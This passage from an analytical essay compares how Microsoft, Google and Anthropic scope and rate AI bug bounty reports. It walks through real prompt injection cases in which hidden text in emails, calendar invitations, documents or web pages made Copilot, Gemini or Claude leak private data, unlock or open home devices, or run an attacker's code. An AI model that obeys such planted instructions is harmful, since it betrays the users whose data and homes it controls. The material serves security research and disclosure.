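Aim's researchers built two weaker versions of EchoLeak before the final one. In one, Copilot's answer contained a link, and the data left only if the employee clicked it. In the other, the employee had to accept an invitation to a website that the attacker had set up on SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. All three versions started with the same kind of email and could expose the same kind of data. Under Microsoft's table, the two weaker versions would be Important and the final one Critical.

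*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, reported in February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the victim's inbox and then offer a link that carried the results in invisible characters. The data leaked only if the victim clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. This earlier leak casts doubt on Reddy and Gujral's suggestion that EchoLeak was the first prompt injection capable of stealing data from a product in general use. Ravia's narrower claim, that EchoLeak was the first to require no specific action by the user, is more plausible.

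Researchers and Microsoft sometimes disagree about how much a required click should lower a severity rating. In June 2026, Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* reported a flaw that let an attacker steal emails, security codes and confidential files with one click. The security company Varonis called it critical, but Microsoft rated it 6.5 out of 10, which is medium on the standard scale, and cited the required click as a mitigating factor.

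It makes sense to consider whether an attack requires a click, because some people will not click and others will report the message as suspicious. Requiring a click reduces the number of likely victims, but it does not reduce how much each victim loses. If an attacker emails 1,000 employees and only 5% click, 50 people still lose their data. A click is also weaker protection when the link appears in an answer from the victim's own assistant, which people may trust more than an email from a stranger.

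### Output that misleads without moving data

In January 2026, the security company Permiso reported a flaw that exploited this trust. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* describes an email with text hidden from the reader. When the recipient asked for a summary, Copilot could add a false security alert about a sign-in from an unknown device, with a link to "secure" the account. Outlook's summary button sometimes detected the hidden text and refused. Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's chat application, was the most likely to comply.

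If the attack had stopped there, Microsoft's table would seem to classify it as a content issue, since the attacker had only influenced the output. But Permiso also found that the hidden text could make Copilot look up the victim's recent Teams messages and include them in the link. Clicking the link could send those messages to the attacker.

Microsoft confirmed the behavior within a week, finished releasing its fixes in March, and rated the flaw Important. In its advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2026-26133* (2026), Microsoft warns that Copilot could present convincing phishing messages whose links led to data exfiltration "or navigation to a malicious site".

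That wording leaves it unclear whether the false alert would have been enough by itself. A link to a malicious site can harm the victim even if it carries no data, which suggests Microsoft gave some weight to the deception. But the advisory classifies the flaw as information disclosure and describes a major loss of confidentiality. Permiso's report contained both kinds of harm, so it can't show how Microsoft would rate the deception alone.

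Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* mentions hidden text that manipulates an AI screening tool into ranking a résumé first. The recruiter gets a false ranking and a better candidate may lose the job, even though the applicant steals no data and, if the tool only recommends candidates, doesn't use the recruiter's permissions.

This attack would have had a higher severity under Microsoft's 2023 rules, because someone uses the manipulated response to make a decision that affects other people. Under the current table, it looks like a content issue. That might change if the tool could send rejections itself, since the attack would then cause an action on the recruiter's behalf. It seems odd for the classification to depend on whether the software sends the rejection or a recruiter sends it on the software's advice, since the rejected candidate is no better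 off in the second case.

Assistants that remember things between conversations raise a similar difficulty. Microsoft warns that an outsider who plants instructions or false facts in an assistant's memory gains persistent influence over its later answers. The attack doesn't have to leak any private data. A researcher could argue that changing the victim's saved memory without permission is a privileged action, which would make the attack easier to classify as a vulnerability than a single misleading summary.

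Microsoft has a practical reason to exclude misleading output. Models make mistakes without any attacker, and ordinary web pages contain bias and falsehoods that end up in summaries. If every distorted answer could qualify, reviewers would have to decide how wrong each one was and how much the error mattered. They can check much more easily whether private data reached someone else's server.

The conventional definition of a vulnerability covers integrity as well as confidentiality. If a stranger secretly rewrites a summary that someone relies on, that is arguably an integrity failure, even if no file has changed. The 2023 rules came closer to covering such cases than the current ones do.

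### Harm to people outside the product

The victim test has a different problem when the user wants the harmful content. For example, a fraudster might jailbreak Copilot to write a scam letter and use it to steal from a pensioner. The pensioner is a victim other than the attacker, but may never have used Copilot. Microsoft's exclusion refers to a security impact on other users, so the jailbreak does not qualify.

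One defense of this result is that Copilot had nothing of the pensioner's to protect and gave the fraudster no access to the pensioner's account, whereas a product that leaks a password fails to protect something that belongs to the victim. The fraudster might also have written a similar letter unaided. The harm depended on what the fraudster did with the letter, but that doesn't set the case apart, because many conventional vulnerabilities also cause little harm until the attacker takes another step, such as using a stolen password.

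The victim test therefore depends on whether a product has failed someone whose data or permissions it handles, not on how much harm results. Read literally, Microsoft's table rates a leak of one person's lunch plans as Critical if it needs no user interaction, but gives no severity rating to a jailbreak that provides real help with a mass attack. This is workable for a team that repairs security flaws, but the ratings would be a misleading guide to which failures are most dangerous.

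In 2023 Microsoft said that out-of-scope scenarios could still be relevant and asked people to report them through the relevant product's feedback channels. It has also argued, in its post on safeguarding AI, that indirect attacks carry a greater risk than jailbreaks because they can give outsiders access to privileged information. This argument is persuasive for a workplace assistant with access to confidential documents, but less so for dangerous knowledge, because a jailbreak that reveals it could harm many people without exposing any private data.

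### How the Copilot bounty has changed

When Microsoft launched the bounty in October 2023, it said the program was based partly on the severity classification it had published that August. The bounty's page also had its own list of vulnerabilities in scope until November 2024, when Microsoft removed the list and referred researchers to the classification instead. As a result, a change in how the classification treats prompt injection can now change what the bounty pays for.

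On February 6, 2025, Microsoft began paying for flaws of Moderate severity, with rewards of up to $5,000. It explained in *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* that even moderate flaws can have significant implications for the security and reliability of its products. Microsoft also began using its classification for online services alongside the one for AI, to judge Copilot's conventional flaws by the same standards as those in its other services.

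This change probably made little difference to prompt injection, because the AI table has no Moderate row for it and goes straight from Important to a content issue. However, the bounty lists a reward for Moderate "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection, so staff might use that level for an attack unusually hard to carry out. The change matters more for conventional web flaws and for some attacks that infer facts about training data.

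In September 2025, Microsoft removed "model manipulation" from the bounty's reward table. This category covers tampering with a model during training, such as by corrupting the data it learns from. Microsoft said it made the change to bring the table into line with its classification. The victim test can't explain the removal, because a corrupted model could harm everyone who uses it.

A more likely explanation is that outsiders could hardly test for such flaws safely. Microsoft's 2023 rules required a demonstrable effect on the finished model. To show this on a live product, a researcher might have to corrupt a model that other customers were using, and the bounty's rules on avoiding harm to customers would discourage that.

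The program's rules have changed little since April 2026, when Microsoft updated its instructions for setting up a test account. The exclusions for attacks that harm only the attacker and for leaked system prompts were the same in November as in May. Microsoft also used both exclusions in a separate bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, where Aim found EchoLeak. That bounty ran for a month in early 2026 and was open only to participants in a hacking event.

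The main change came in October, when Microsoft (2026) began grading reports across its bounty programs as Complete or Not Complete. In the Copilot bounty, these grades replaced three levels of report quality. A complete report of a Critical prompt injection in the inference manipulation category now earns $8,000, and an incomplete one earns $800. Under the May rules, even a low-quality report of the same flaw earned $2,000. The new grades don't change which findings count as vulnerabilities, but they reduce the payment for a poorly documented one.

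## Google's rules on unauthorized actions by AI assistants

Microsoft sorts reports about AI into vulnerabilities and content issues. Google has another category, abuse risks, and from 2023 to 2025 it handled reports about its AI products under the rules for that category. An abuse risk is a feature that works as designed but that someone can use against other people. Many attacks on AI assistants fit this description. For example, if a stranger's message makes an assistant open a window, the assistant is using the same feature as when its owner asks it to open one.

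### Vulnerabilities and abuse risks

Google says its general bounty covers design or implementation flaws that substantially affect "the confidentiality or integrity of user data". Its engineers try to fix these flaws. Google later expanded the bounty to cover methods of abuse, which its Trust & Safety team reviews (Google, 2018).

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* illustrate the difference with a social network app that lets people import their contacts to see which friends already use it. If the app doesn't limit lookups, a spammer can use the feature to build a large database of users. The remedy is a quota, because removing the feature would take something useful away from everyone else. Google says abuse risks are often inherent in features that should stay but need protection against exploitation at scale.

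This makes the fixability argument less important, since Google can reward a report about a problem it will never eliminate if the report helps it make abuse harder. An assistant's ability to read email from strangers is a similar case, because Google can't remove it without making the assistant much less useful.

Google expects a report to describe a method of abuse. A way to post large numbers of fake reviews on Google Maps without detection qualifies, but a report that one restaurant has fake reviews does not. A valid report leads to a change in the product's code, while Google handles the removal of individual pieces of abusive content through other channels (Google, 2020).

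According to Google's *What is an abuse risk?*, staff first decide whether a report describes a vulnerability, a significant abuse risk or neither. A report is likely to fail if it has no clear victim or the attack affects only the attacker's own use of the product. The attack must also work at scale or have consequences for privacy. Reviewers then estimate the attack's probability and impact. This can take longer than checking an ordinary bug because they must consider what a real abuser would want and how they would proceed.

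### The 2023 criteria

In October 2023, Google (2023) published its criteria for bug reports about its AI products. A prompt injection qualified if it was invisible to the victim and changed the state of the victim's account or anything belonging to them. For example, deleting the victim's files would change the account's state, but giving a rude answer would not. Backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, qualified only if the model's output changed a victim's account or data.

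Taken literally, this condition excludes a serious kind of attack, in which a thief copies private messages without changing the account. Google could still accept a report of such an attack, because the criteria also covered any AI flaw that clearly met the company's general standards for security or abuse.

Google also accepted injections into tools whose answers people use to make decisions that directly affect victims. The résumé with hidden text would probably have qualified because it disadvantages the other applicants, though it would not qualify under Microsoft's current table. Google's criteria also covered extraction of system prompts containing sensitive information, which Microsoft now excludes.

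The criteria excluded false, misleading or forbidden content that people generate in their own sessions, including through jailbreaks. Google separately excluded harmful uses of AI that other tools already make possible, such as getting a dangerous answer that is available online. A jailbreak that revealed new information would avoid this second exclusion, but it would still be out of scope if the user got the answer in their own session.

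### The 2025 program

These rules confused some researchers. Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, security engineering managers at Google, acknowledge in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear". In October 2025, Google moved AI reports out of the abuse program and into a new AI Vulnerability Reward Program. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the new program covers issues in which interaction with a language model or other generative AI is integral to the problem. It would therefore not cover an ordinary flaw in the login page of Gemini, Google's assistant.

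The new program has eight categories, which the table describes in plain terms.

| Category | What the attack does |
|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data, with a clear security impact |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks a victim's sensitive information without that person's approval |
| Phishing enablement | Plants a convincing, persistent fake on a Google-branded page that other users see, with no label marking it as user content |
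| Model theft | Copies a model's complete, confidential parameters |
| Context manipulation | Persistently manipulates another person's AI environment |
| Access control bypass | Extracts data that is not security-sensitive by getting around access controls |
| Unauthorized use of features | Turns on features on Google's servers without authorization |
| Denial of service | Persistently stops an AI service from working for other users |

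Google labels two of the categories S and the other six A, apparently for security and abuse. But one table now lists the rewards for both groups, and one panel reviews the reports. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* says the panel pays the highest reward available under either label. A researcher who finds a way to misuse a legitimate feature through a hidden instruction no longer has to determine whether Google would call it a security vulnerability or an abuse risk.

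Google's highest base reward, $20,000, is for reports of rogue actions in flagship products such as Search, Gemini and Gmail. Reports of sensitive data leaks from the same products earn up to $15,000. Google ranks actions above leaks only for these flagship products. In its second tier of products, both kinds of attack have the same maximum reward. Microsoft rates such leaks and actions equally.

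### Why Google excludes jailbreaks

SecurityWeek reports that the program excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, but TechRadar lists prompt injections as covered. Both accounts can be right if Google pays for what an attack achieves rather than for the technique. A direct prompt injection that only changes what Gemini tells the person who typed it earns nothing, while an indirect injection that makes Gemini send someone's email to a stranger falls under data exfiltration.

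Google says it "cares deeply" about the excluded problems but does not consider a bounty "the right format for addressing content-related issues", as Infosecurity Magazine and SecurityWeek report. The bounty's main purpose is to encourage reports of security vulnerabilities and abuse with timely and valuable rewards. Google asks people to report content problems through the feedback functions in its products, with details of the model, the context and other metadata. A feedback button can probably collect these details more reliably than an email can.

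Google's reasoning resembles its old rule that individual pieces of abusive content belong in a product's own reporting channel. That reasoning works well for a single bad answer but less well for a universal jailbreak, which is more like a technique for posting fake reviews than like one restaurant's fake reviews. The requirement for a clear victim explains the exclusion better, as it does at Microsoft.

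*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Google should probably reward jailbreaks that reveal dangerous information. Google's stated reasons don't fully answer this argument. Dangerous information may need a different kind of program, but that doesn't explain why people who report it should get only a feedback form.

Google appears to have kept the program's scope unchanged in 2026, as the forum post lists essentially the same categories, exclusions and top base reward. The changes Google announced that year affected other Google bounties. In spring, it cut standard Chrome rewards because AI tools had made it easy to produce detailed reports of little value, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million*. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google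 to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that by early October, Google had stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty after a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions.

### What makes an action rogue

One of Google's examples of a rogue action is an indirect prompt injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. The lock and its connection to the assistant work properly, but Gemini uses its permission to unlock the door on an attacker's instructions.

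Google's definition of "rogue" refers to attacks, not to an assistant acting on its own initiative. If Gemini misunderstands a request to tidy the calendar and deletes an important appointment, nobody has attacked the user. Google would probably treat the deletion as an ordinary error or an alignment issue, meaning a failure of the model to do what its users or developers intend. The same deletion could qualify for the program's highest reward if a stranger had planted an instruction that caused it.

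The definition also requires a "clear security impact", a phrase absent from the 2023 rule on prompt injections. Unlocking a door clearly has such an impact. Turning on a lamp changes the state of a device in someone's home, but a reviewer might reasonably question whether it did any harm.

### The calendar-invitation study

Researchers had already carried out attacks like the one in Google's example. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested Gemini on the web and on phones, and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. The attacker needed little more than the victim's email address, and sent the victim an email, a shared document or a meeting invitation. The title of the email or invitation contained instructions for Gemini.

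Gemini divides its work among agents for email, the calendar, home devices and other services. A coordinating model reads the user's request and decides which agents to use. As a safeguard, only the coordinator can start an agent, and each agent keeps its working text private, but the coordinator still reads each agent's output. When the victim asked about upcoming meetings, the calendar agent returned their titles, and the coordinator followed the instructions in the attacker's title. In many of the demonstrations, the harmful action came a little later, after the user had thanked Gemini.

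The researchers describe 14 scenarios in five classes, covering attacks that influence a single conversation, alter Gemini's long-term memory, misuse the agent that read the malicious text, start a different agent, or launch another app on an Android phone. The table compares some of the outcomes with the categories Google introduced two months after the study appeared. The right-hand column is inferred from Google's definitions and does not record its decisions.

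| Outcome | Risk rating in the study | Likely place in Google's 2025 program |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a window in the user's home | Critical | Rogue actions |
| Streaming live video of the user through Zoom | Critical | Rogue actions or sensitive data exfiltration |
| Stealing information from the user's email | Critical | Sensitive data exfiltration |
| Turning on the boiler or the lights | High | Rogue actions, if the panel sees a clear security impact |
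| Deleting calendar events | Medium | Rogue actions, on the same condition |
| Planting disinformation in Gemini's long-term memory | Low | Context manipulation |
| Reading abusive messages aloud to the user | High | No obvious category |

The abusive message is the hardest of these to classify. In the demonstration, Google Assistant gave the user a false medical diagnosis along with threats and insults. The message resembles a content issue because it changed nothing in the account and leaked nothing. But Google's 2023 exclusion applied to content that people deliberately generate in their own sessions, and someone else's instructions produced this message. The panel can reward other security or abuse issues at its discretion, and this would be a good case for doing so.

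### How the researchers rated the risks

Nassi and colleagues adapted their ratings from a standard for assessing cybersecurity risks in cars. They scored each scenario's financial, operational, safety and privacy impact, and took the highest of the four. They then scored likelihood from 0 to 3 on six factors: the equipment, expertise and knowledge an attacker needs, the opportunity to attack, the preparation time, and how much the victim has to do. They used a grid to combine impact and likelihood into a rating.

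On this scale, four scenarios were critical, two very high, four high, three medium and one low. The paper reports that 73% of the threats were high or worse, though 10 out of 14 is 71%. Besides the three critical outcomes in the table, the researchers gave the top rating to a worm that would steal a victim's contacts and email itself to them.

The ratings depend heavily on where the researchers set their thresholds. The paper's description of a typical attack implies scores of 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 on the six factors, an average of 2.5, and "very likely" begins at 2.4. If any one score were a point lower, the average would fall to about 2.3, which would reduce the likelihood to "likely" and a critical risk to very high. More importantly, none of the factors measures how often Gemini obeys the hidden instructions, so an attack that succeeds once in 20 attempts could receive the same score as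 one that always works.

The evidence also varies by scenario. The paper describes working attacks on home devices, the calendar and the phone's camera, but it only argues that a worm would be possible. For disinformation in long-term memory, it relies on an earlier demonstration by Johann Rehberger. The email theft extracted only a subject line. Even so, the attacks opened windows and streamed video through a live product, which is enough to show that indirect prompt injection can harm people outside the chat window.

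### Google's response

The researchers reported the attacks through Google's bounty on February 22, 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop defenses and met the researchers in March. It later said it had deployed the defenses to all users before the findings became public.

In its full response, printed in the paper, Google called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of the attacks. It still treated the report as urgent and sped up work already in progress. It began asking users to approve potentially risky operations, including those that control devices or involve more than one app. It also improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. Google then reran the original attacks and many variations, and said this confirmed that the defenses were robust, but it published no success rates.

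Nassi and colleagues estimate that the defenses they recommend would reduce the risks to between very low and medium. They recalculated the scores by assuming that an attacker would need much more expertise, equipment and time to defeat those defenses, and did not measure the effect of Google's repairs. Their recommendations overlap with Google's defenses, particularly in asking users for confirmation, but also include measures that Google's response does not mention.

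### When broad permission is not enough

Someone who connects Gemini to their windows gives it permission to open them, but that permission doesn't specify whose requests Gemini should carry out. If the permission alone made an action authorized, opening a window on a stranger's instructions would count as authorized, and so would almost everything else in the study. David C's description of a language model as a confusable deputy fits this situation.

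One way to judge whether an action is unauthorized is to check where the instruction came from. Nassi and colleagues propose a defense that does roughly this, in which the assistant works out its response with and without the outside material and asks for confirmation if the results differ. For example, a request to list today's meetings should not open a window. If the window opens only when the assistant has read a particular invitation, the invitation caused it.

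This works less well when the user wants the assistant to act on other people's messages. Suppose a user tells Gemini to handle the day's meeting requests, and a colleague writes to move lunch to one o'clock. Gemini should change the calendar as the colleague asked. If the same message also tells Gemini to forward the user's other appointments, that part is an attack. Both instructions come from the same person, so the reviewer can't tell them apart by source and has to ask whether each action falls within the task the user assigned.

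Accepting outside material only from people the user knows would not solve this either. The study's possible attackers include a boss, a spouse and a former friend. Any of them may have a good reason to send a calendar invitation but no right to find out where the victim is.

Google's definition of a rogue action avoids some of these difficulties by focusing on the attack and its effect. A researcher has to show that an attack changed the victim's account or data in a way that clearly affects security, but doesn't have to show that the assistant exceeded its technical permissions. The panel still has to judge ambiguous tasks case by case, though the clearest attacks, such as one that makes the assistant unlock a door after the user asks about meetings, require little judgment.

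### Whether a confirmation moves responsibility to the user

Google's new confirmations make many attacks harder, but they also raise the question of who is responsible if a user approves a malicious action. Under Google's general bounty rules as of February 2025, a flaw that needs "exceedingly unlikely user interaction" may not qualify, and one that needs significant interaction can earn a smaller reward. If the AI panel follows the same approach, the need for a user's approval would reduce the reward in some cases, but the flaw would not automatically be treated as the user's mistake.

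Nassi and colleagues argue that developers can't rely on users to make up for a system's weaknesses, because most users are not security experts. They therefore exclude a countdown with a cancel button from the defenses they count when estimating the remaining risk, but they include several defenses that require the user's confirmation. If the user does nothing, an action such as opening a window goes ahead when a countdown ends but is blocked when a confirmation request goes unanswered.

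Approval protects users only if they understand what they are approving. A user who had asked only about meetings would have reason to be suspicious if the assistant asked, "Open the bedroom window?" They would learn much less from a general request to "continue." Even an accurate question can mislead if it doesn't mention that the action was suggested by a stranger's invitation. People may also approve by habit if the assistant asks about every small step, so a company can't make an assistant safe just by adding more questions.

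A well-designed confirmation makes a bounty report easier to judge. Before Google added these checks, a reviewer had to decide whether the user's broad permission covered a particular action. If Gemini is supposed to ask before it unlocks a door and an injected instruction makes it skip the question, it has clearly failed to work as Google designed it. If Gemini asks but hides what will happen, the user's click is weak evidence of consent. The case for holding the user responsible is strongest when Gemini accurately describes the action and its source, and the user approves it anyway.

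## Anthropic's rules for Claude Code and a data-theft report first closed as a safety issue

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, relies on the user's approval even more than Gemini does. It can edit files and run commands on the user's own computer, so Anthropic has to decide what a user has agreed to and who is responsible for the result. Its bounty rules are fairly precise about this, but less clear about attacks in which a stranger's text takes control of the model. In October 2025, under earlier rules with the same weakness, Anthropic rejected a report that Claude could be made to hand over a user's private data, then reversed the decision within five days.

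### From disclosure program to public bounty

Anthropic's first disclosure policy on HackerOne, dated August 6, 2024, did not mention AI. It excluded attacks that people carry out on themselves, unless the researcher could show how to attack another user. This rule was close to Microsoft's victim test, but it lasted only four weeks.

In September 2024 Anthropic replaced that policy with one that covered "technical vulnerabilities", such as SQL injection, in its websites, apps and other online systems. The new policy excluded "content issues with model prompts and responses" and "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" (deliberately attacking the models to find weaknesses). Anthropic kept both exclusions until it closed the program in May 2026, though it revised other parts of the policy. From February 2026, for example, researchers had to supply a working demonstration, and Anthropic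 could dismiss false or theoretical reports written by AI.

Anthropic also ran private bounties on HackerOne, some for security flaws and some for weaknesses in its models. The public bounty of May 7, 2026 covers only security flaws in what Anthropic calls "infrastructure and code". It excludes issues with a model's content and responses, including jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic pays for some jailbreaks through separate programs.

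The bounty no longer excludes adversarial testing, which is a research method. Its current exclusion is based on what the model produces. Someone who manipulates Claude to steal data therefore has a stronger case under the new rules, but prompt injection does not appear in them. Anthropic appears not to have revised the rules since May.

### The user's permission as the boundary

A developer might ask Claude Code to find out why a program crashes. Claude Code then reads the program's files, changes some of them and runs tests. It may also read documentation on the web or code written by strangers, either of which could contain hidden instructions. The commands it runs have the developer's access to the computer, so a malicious one could do a lot of damage.

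According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code starts with read-only permission in Manual mode. It asks before editing a file or running a command, except for a set of commands that only read information. The user can approve an action once or allow it from then on.

The user's approval therefore works as a trust boundary. As with Gemini's confirmations, skipping the approval request is a clear failure of the product, and such bypasses are vulnerabilities under Anthropic's bounty rules.

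Anthropic has applied the same principle to a feature that lets Claude Code operate other programs on Mac. CodeAnt AI's *A Finder Authorization Bypass in Claude Code Computer Use on macOS* describes a flaw that let Claude Code control programs the user had not approved. Anthropic rated the flaw High and fixed it.

Anthropic has become more careful in describing what Claude Code's permission prompts protect. In June 2026 it wrote that Claude Code could write only inside the folder where the user started it, unless the user gave explicit permission, and described this limit as a clear security boundary. By November it had changed the documentation to state that "the boundary is a permission prompt", and that an approved command could still write anywhere the user's account could. A researcher might have argued from the June wording that an approved command crossed the boundary if it changed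 files elsewhere, but under the November wording such changes are expected behavior. Users who want a firmer limit on commands have to turn on a sandbox, which the operating system enforces.

### Bypasses that may count as duplicates

When the public bounty opened, Anthropic was already working on a general fix for bypasses of the prompt that guards commands. Under its rules, Anthropic still welcomes reports of these bypasses but will probably close them as duplicates if the general fix will cover them.

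A duplicate is normally a flaw that someone else has already reported. Under these rules, a researcher could find a bypass that nobody knew about and still earn nothing because Anthropic has planned a repair but not finished it. The researcher can't check beforehand whether the planned repair covers the bypass, and the rules don't say when it will be finished.

The policy is easier to defend if the bypasses share a cause. Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities that result from one underlying issue. If Claude Code's method for identifying commands that need approval is flawed, improving it could stop many bypasses at once.

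Anthropic can therefore close a report as a duplicate even when it considers the bypass harmful and the model's behavior wrong. These closures give researchers less reason to report bypasses while users are still exposed to them. Anthropic could reduce this problem by paying a smaller reward for any bypass its engineers had not already listed.

### Automatic acceptance of edits

Users can set Claude Code to accept edits automatically, which lets it change any file in its working folder without asking for approval. Anthropic acknowledges in its bounty rules that other software on the computer may run some of these files. It holds the user who turned the setting on responsible for this and does not consider it a vulnerability in Claude Code.

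A downloaded file might contain hidden instructions that lead Claude Code to add a malicious line to one of the project's scripts. If the developer's other tools run that script automatically, the attacker's code runs on the developer's computer, even though Claude Code never asked to run a command.

Anthropic has a reasonable argument that this is not a bypass. The setting allowed edits, Claude Code made an edit, and a different program ran the result. People edit code so that a computer will run it, and Anthropic can't control every program that might. If it treated every dangerous edit as a vulnerability, it would have to judge the quality of the model's code, which is much closer to judging content.

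However, a user who agrees to edits may not have agreed to run whatever they contain. In the November documentation, this mode also approves a fixed set of commands, such as those for moving and deleting files within the project folder, but Claude Code still asks about other commands. A user could easily conclude that nothing else will run without permission. The user also can't tell from the setting whether an edit came from a stranger's instructions.

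This attack might well qualify under Microsoft's victim test, because an outsider caused it and the developer suffered the harm. Anthropic's rule gives more weight to the developer's earlier choice to turn on automatic edits. But that choice covers only what the setting allows, so it would not cover Claude Code editing files outside the folder without asking.

### When a classifier gives permission

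Anthropic has since published evidence that people often approve requests without reading them carefully. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so that number alone proves little. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

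Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 earlier requests. The testers may have had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects, but habit and fatigue are more likely explanations for the drop during a session.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began using auto mode by default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a separate model called a classifier judges whether actions are safe, which replaces most requests for the user's approval. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. Anthropic's case for the change is strong if the alternative is a tired user clicking "yes", but a classifier's prediction that an action is safe is not evidence that the user agreed to it.

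The difference mattered within two weeks. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Johann Rehberger, who had earlier found leaks in Microsoft's Copilot, got Claude Code in auto mode to run an attacker's code after it was asked to summarize a web page. Rehberger tried three versions of the attack five times each, and they succeeded in 60% to 80% of attempts. Fifteen attempts are too few to establish an exact rate, but the attack worked repeatedly.

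Anthropic told Rehberger that the product was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, the company called auto mode a convenience feature that relied on "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Under this view, a classifier mistake is not a vulnerability in the way that a missing permission request is. In its announcement, Anthropic had also said that auto mode does not eliminate risk and advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

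According to the same announcement, none of 720 attempted prompt injections succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models in auto mode. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using attacks developed against an older Claude model. Auto mode resisted those attacks, but Rehberger showed that an attacker could still find another by building one for the product itself.

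Rehberger's attack may not have been a prompt injection. Simon Willison (2026), crediting an online commenter, points out that Claude never followed malicious instructions from the website. It took a series of apparently sensible steps in an environment the attacker had set up, and the last step ran the attacker's file. Willison calls this a "confused environment attack". A rule that covered only prompt injections might miss it, although the harm to the user would be the same.

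Rehberger and Willison both recommend running such agents in a sandbox. If Anthropic doesn't treat the classifier as a security boundary, the sandbox is the most obvious alternative. A report that Claude Code had escaped the sandbox would be much easier to classify as either a security vulnerability or model behavior.

### Rehberger's October 2025 report

Rehberger's dispute with Anthropic ten months earlier involved the Claude chat assistant. Anthropic had recently let Claude connect to the internet from the sandbox where it runs code. Briefly's *Anthropic's Claude convinced to exfiltrate private data* notes that this access was on by default for Pro and Max accounts but not for Team and Enterprise accounts.

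The default setting was supposed to let Claude reach only a short list of sites for installing software. In *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, Rehberger reports that the list also included Anthropic's own API, which programs can use to upload files to an Anthropic account.

In Rehberger's demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarize a document that contained hidden instructions. Claude copied the user's most recent conversation into a file and uploaded it to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network restrictions allowed the upload because they checked only whether the data was going to an approved service, not whose account would receive it.

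Anthropic's documentation listed an upload limit of 30 megabytes per file, and an attacker could send several files. The attack worked on Rehberger's first try, but Claude then refused repeated attempts until Rehberger revised the instructions. Rehberger did not publish the final version.

Rehberger reported the problem through HackerOne on October 25, 2025. An hour later, Anthropic's program closed the report as "explicitly out of scope," saying it was a model safety issue. The public disclosure policy at the time excluded adversarial testing of models and issues with their responses. A broad reading of those exclusions could easily cover this report, since Rehberger had tested Claude with adversarial text. The quick reply also suggests that the reviewer classified the report by its technique and spent little time on its effects.

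Rehberger published the finding. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic then told Rehberger the flaw was in scope. In an October 30 update, Rehberger wrote that Anthropic had confirmed that data exfiltration vulnerabilities in general are in scope. The company said it should not have closed the report and blamed a "process hiccup".

That explanation implies that the rules were sound and someone had misapplied them. The reviewer may have made a mistake, but the wording made it easy to do so. OpenAI's 2023 rules also excluded problems with a model's responses, but expressly allowed reports that showed a further security impact on one of its services. Anthropic had no equivalent exception and did not add one after the dispute. Its exclusion for adversarial testing remained for another six months.

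### Why the report fits both descriptions

There was an argument for calling Rehberger's finding model behavior. Claude read text and followed the instructions in it, which is how people normally use a language model. The upload feature accepted a valid account, and the sandbox contacted an approved service. If Claude had refused the hidden instructions, as it did in many of Rehberger's attempts, no data would have leaked. Training a model to refuse more reliably is the same kind of work companies do to stop jailbreaks.

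Anthropic's documentation partly supported this interpretation. It warned that outsiders could trick Claude into sending them information, and advised users to watch what Claude did and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. It also suggested using the thumbs-down button to report problems, which is the same button people use to complain about a bad answer.

But the finding also meets the conventional definition of a vulnerability. An outsider obtained someone else's private conversation, which is a failure of confidentiality. The user had only asked for a summary. Once the file reached the attacker's account, the harm was the same whether Claude had disclosed it because of weak training or a programming error.

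The two descriptions refer to different parts of the same attack, and each part suggests a different repair.

| What happened | Why the attack could continue | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude followed the document's hidden instructions | The model did not reliably separate the user's request from a stranger's text | Better training and filters, which can reduce such failures but not rule them out |
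| Claude retrieved a private conversation | It could use the user's data while working on a stranger's document | Less access to private data while Claude handles outside material |
| The sandbox sent the file to another account | The network rules approved the service without checking the account | A rule that limits uploads to the account of the user who is logged in |

Rehberger proposed the last of these repairs. It would stop this leak even if Claude kept obeying the hidden instructions, and programmers could make the change without retraining the model. So even the fixability argument would not justify rejecting this report. Rehberger warned that other approved sites might permit similar leaks, but closing this route would still prevent a specific kind of theft.

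Rehberger argues that "safety protects you from accidents" while security protects you from adversaries. This explains why a malicious document is a security concern, but it doesn't fully explain the boundaries of Anthropic's bounty. A person who jailbreaks Claude is also an adversary, yet Anthropic treats jailbreaks as a safety issue. Rehberger's attack differs because the adversary got another user's data. There would be no breach if users told Claude to upload their own conversations to a second account they owned, even though Claude might obey just as readily.

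### After Anthropic accepted the report

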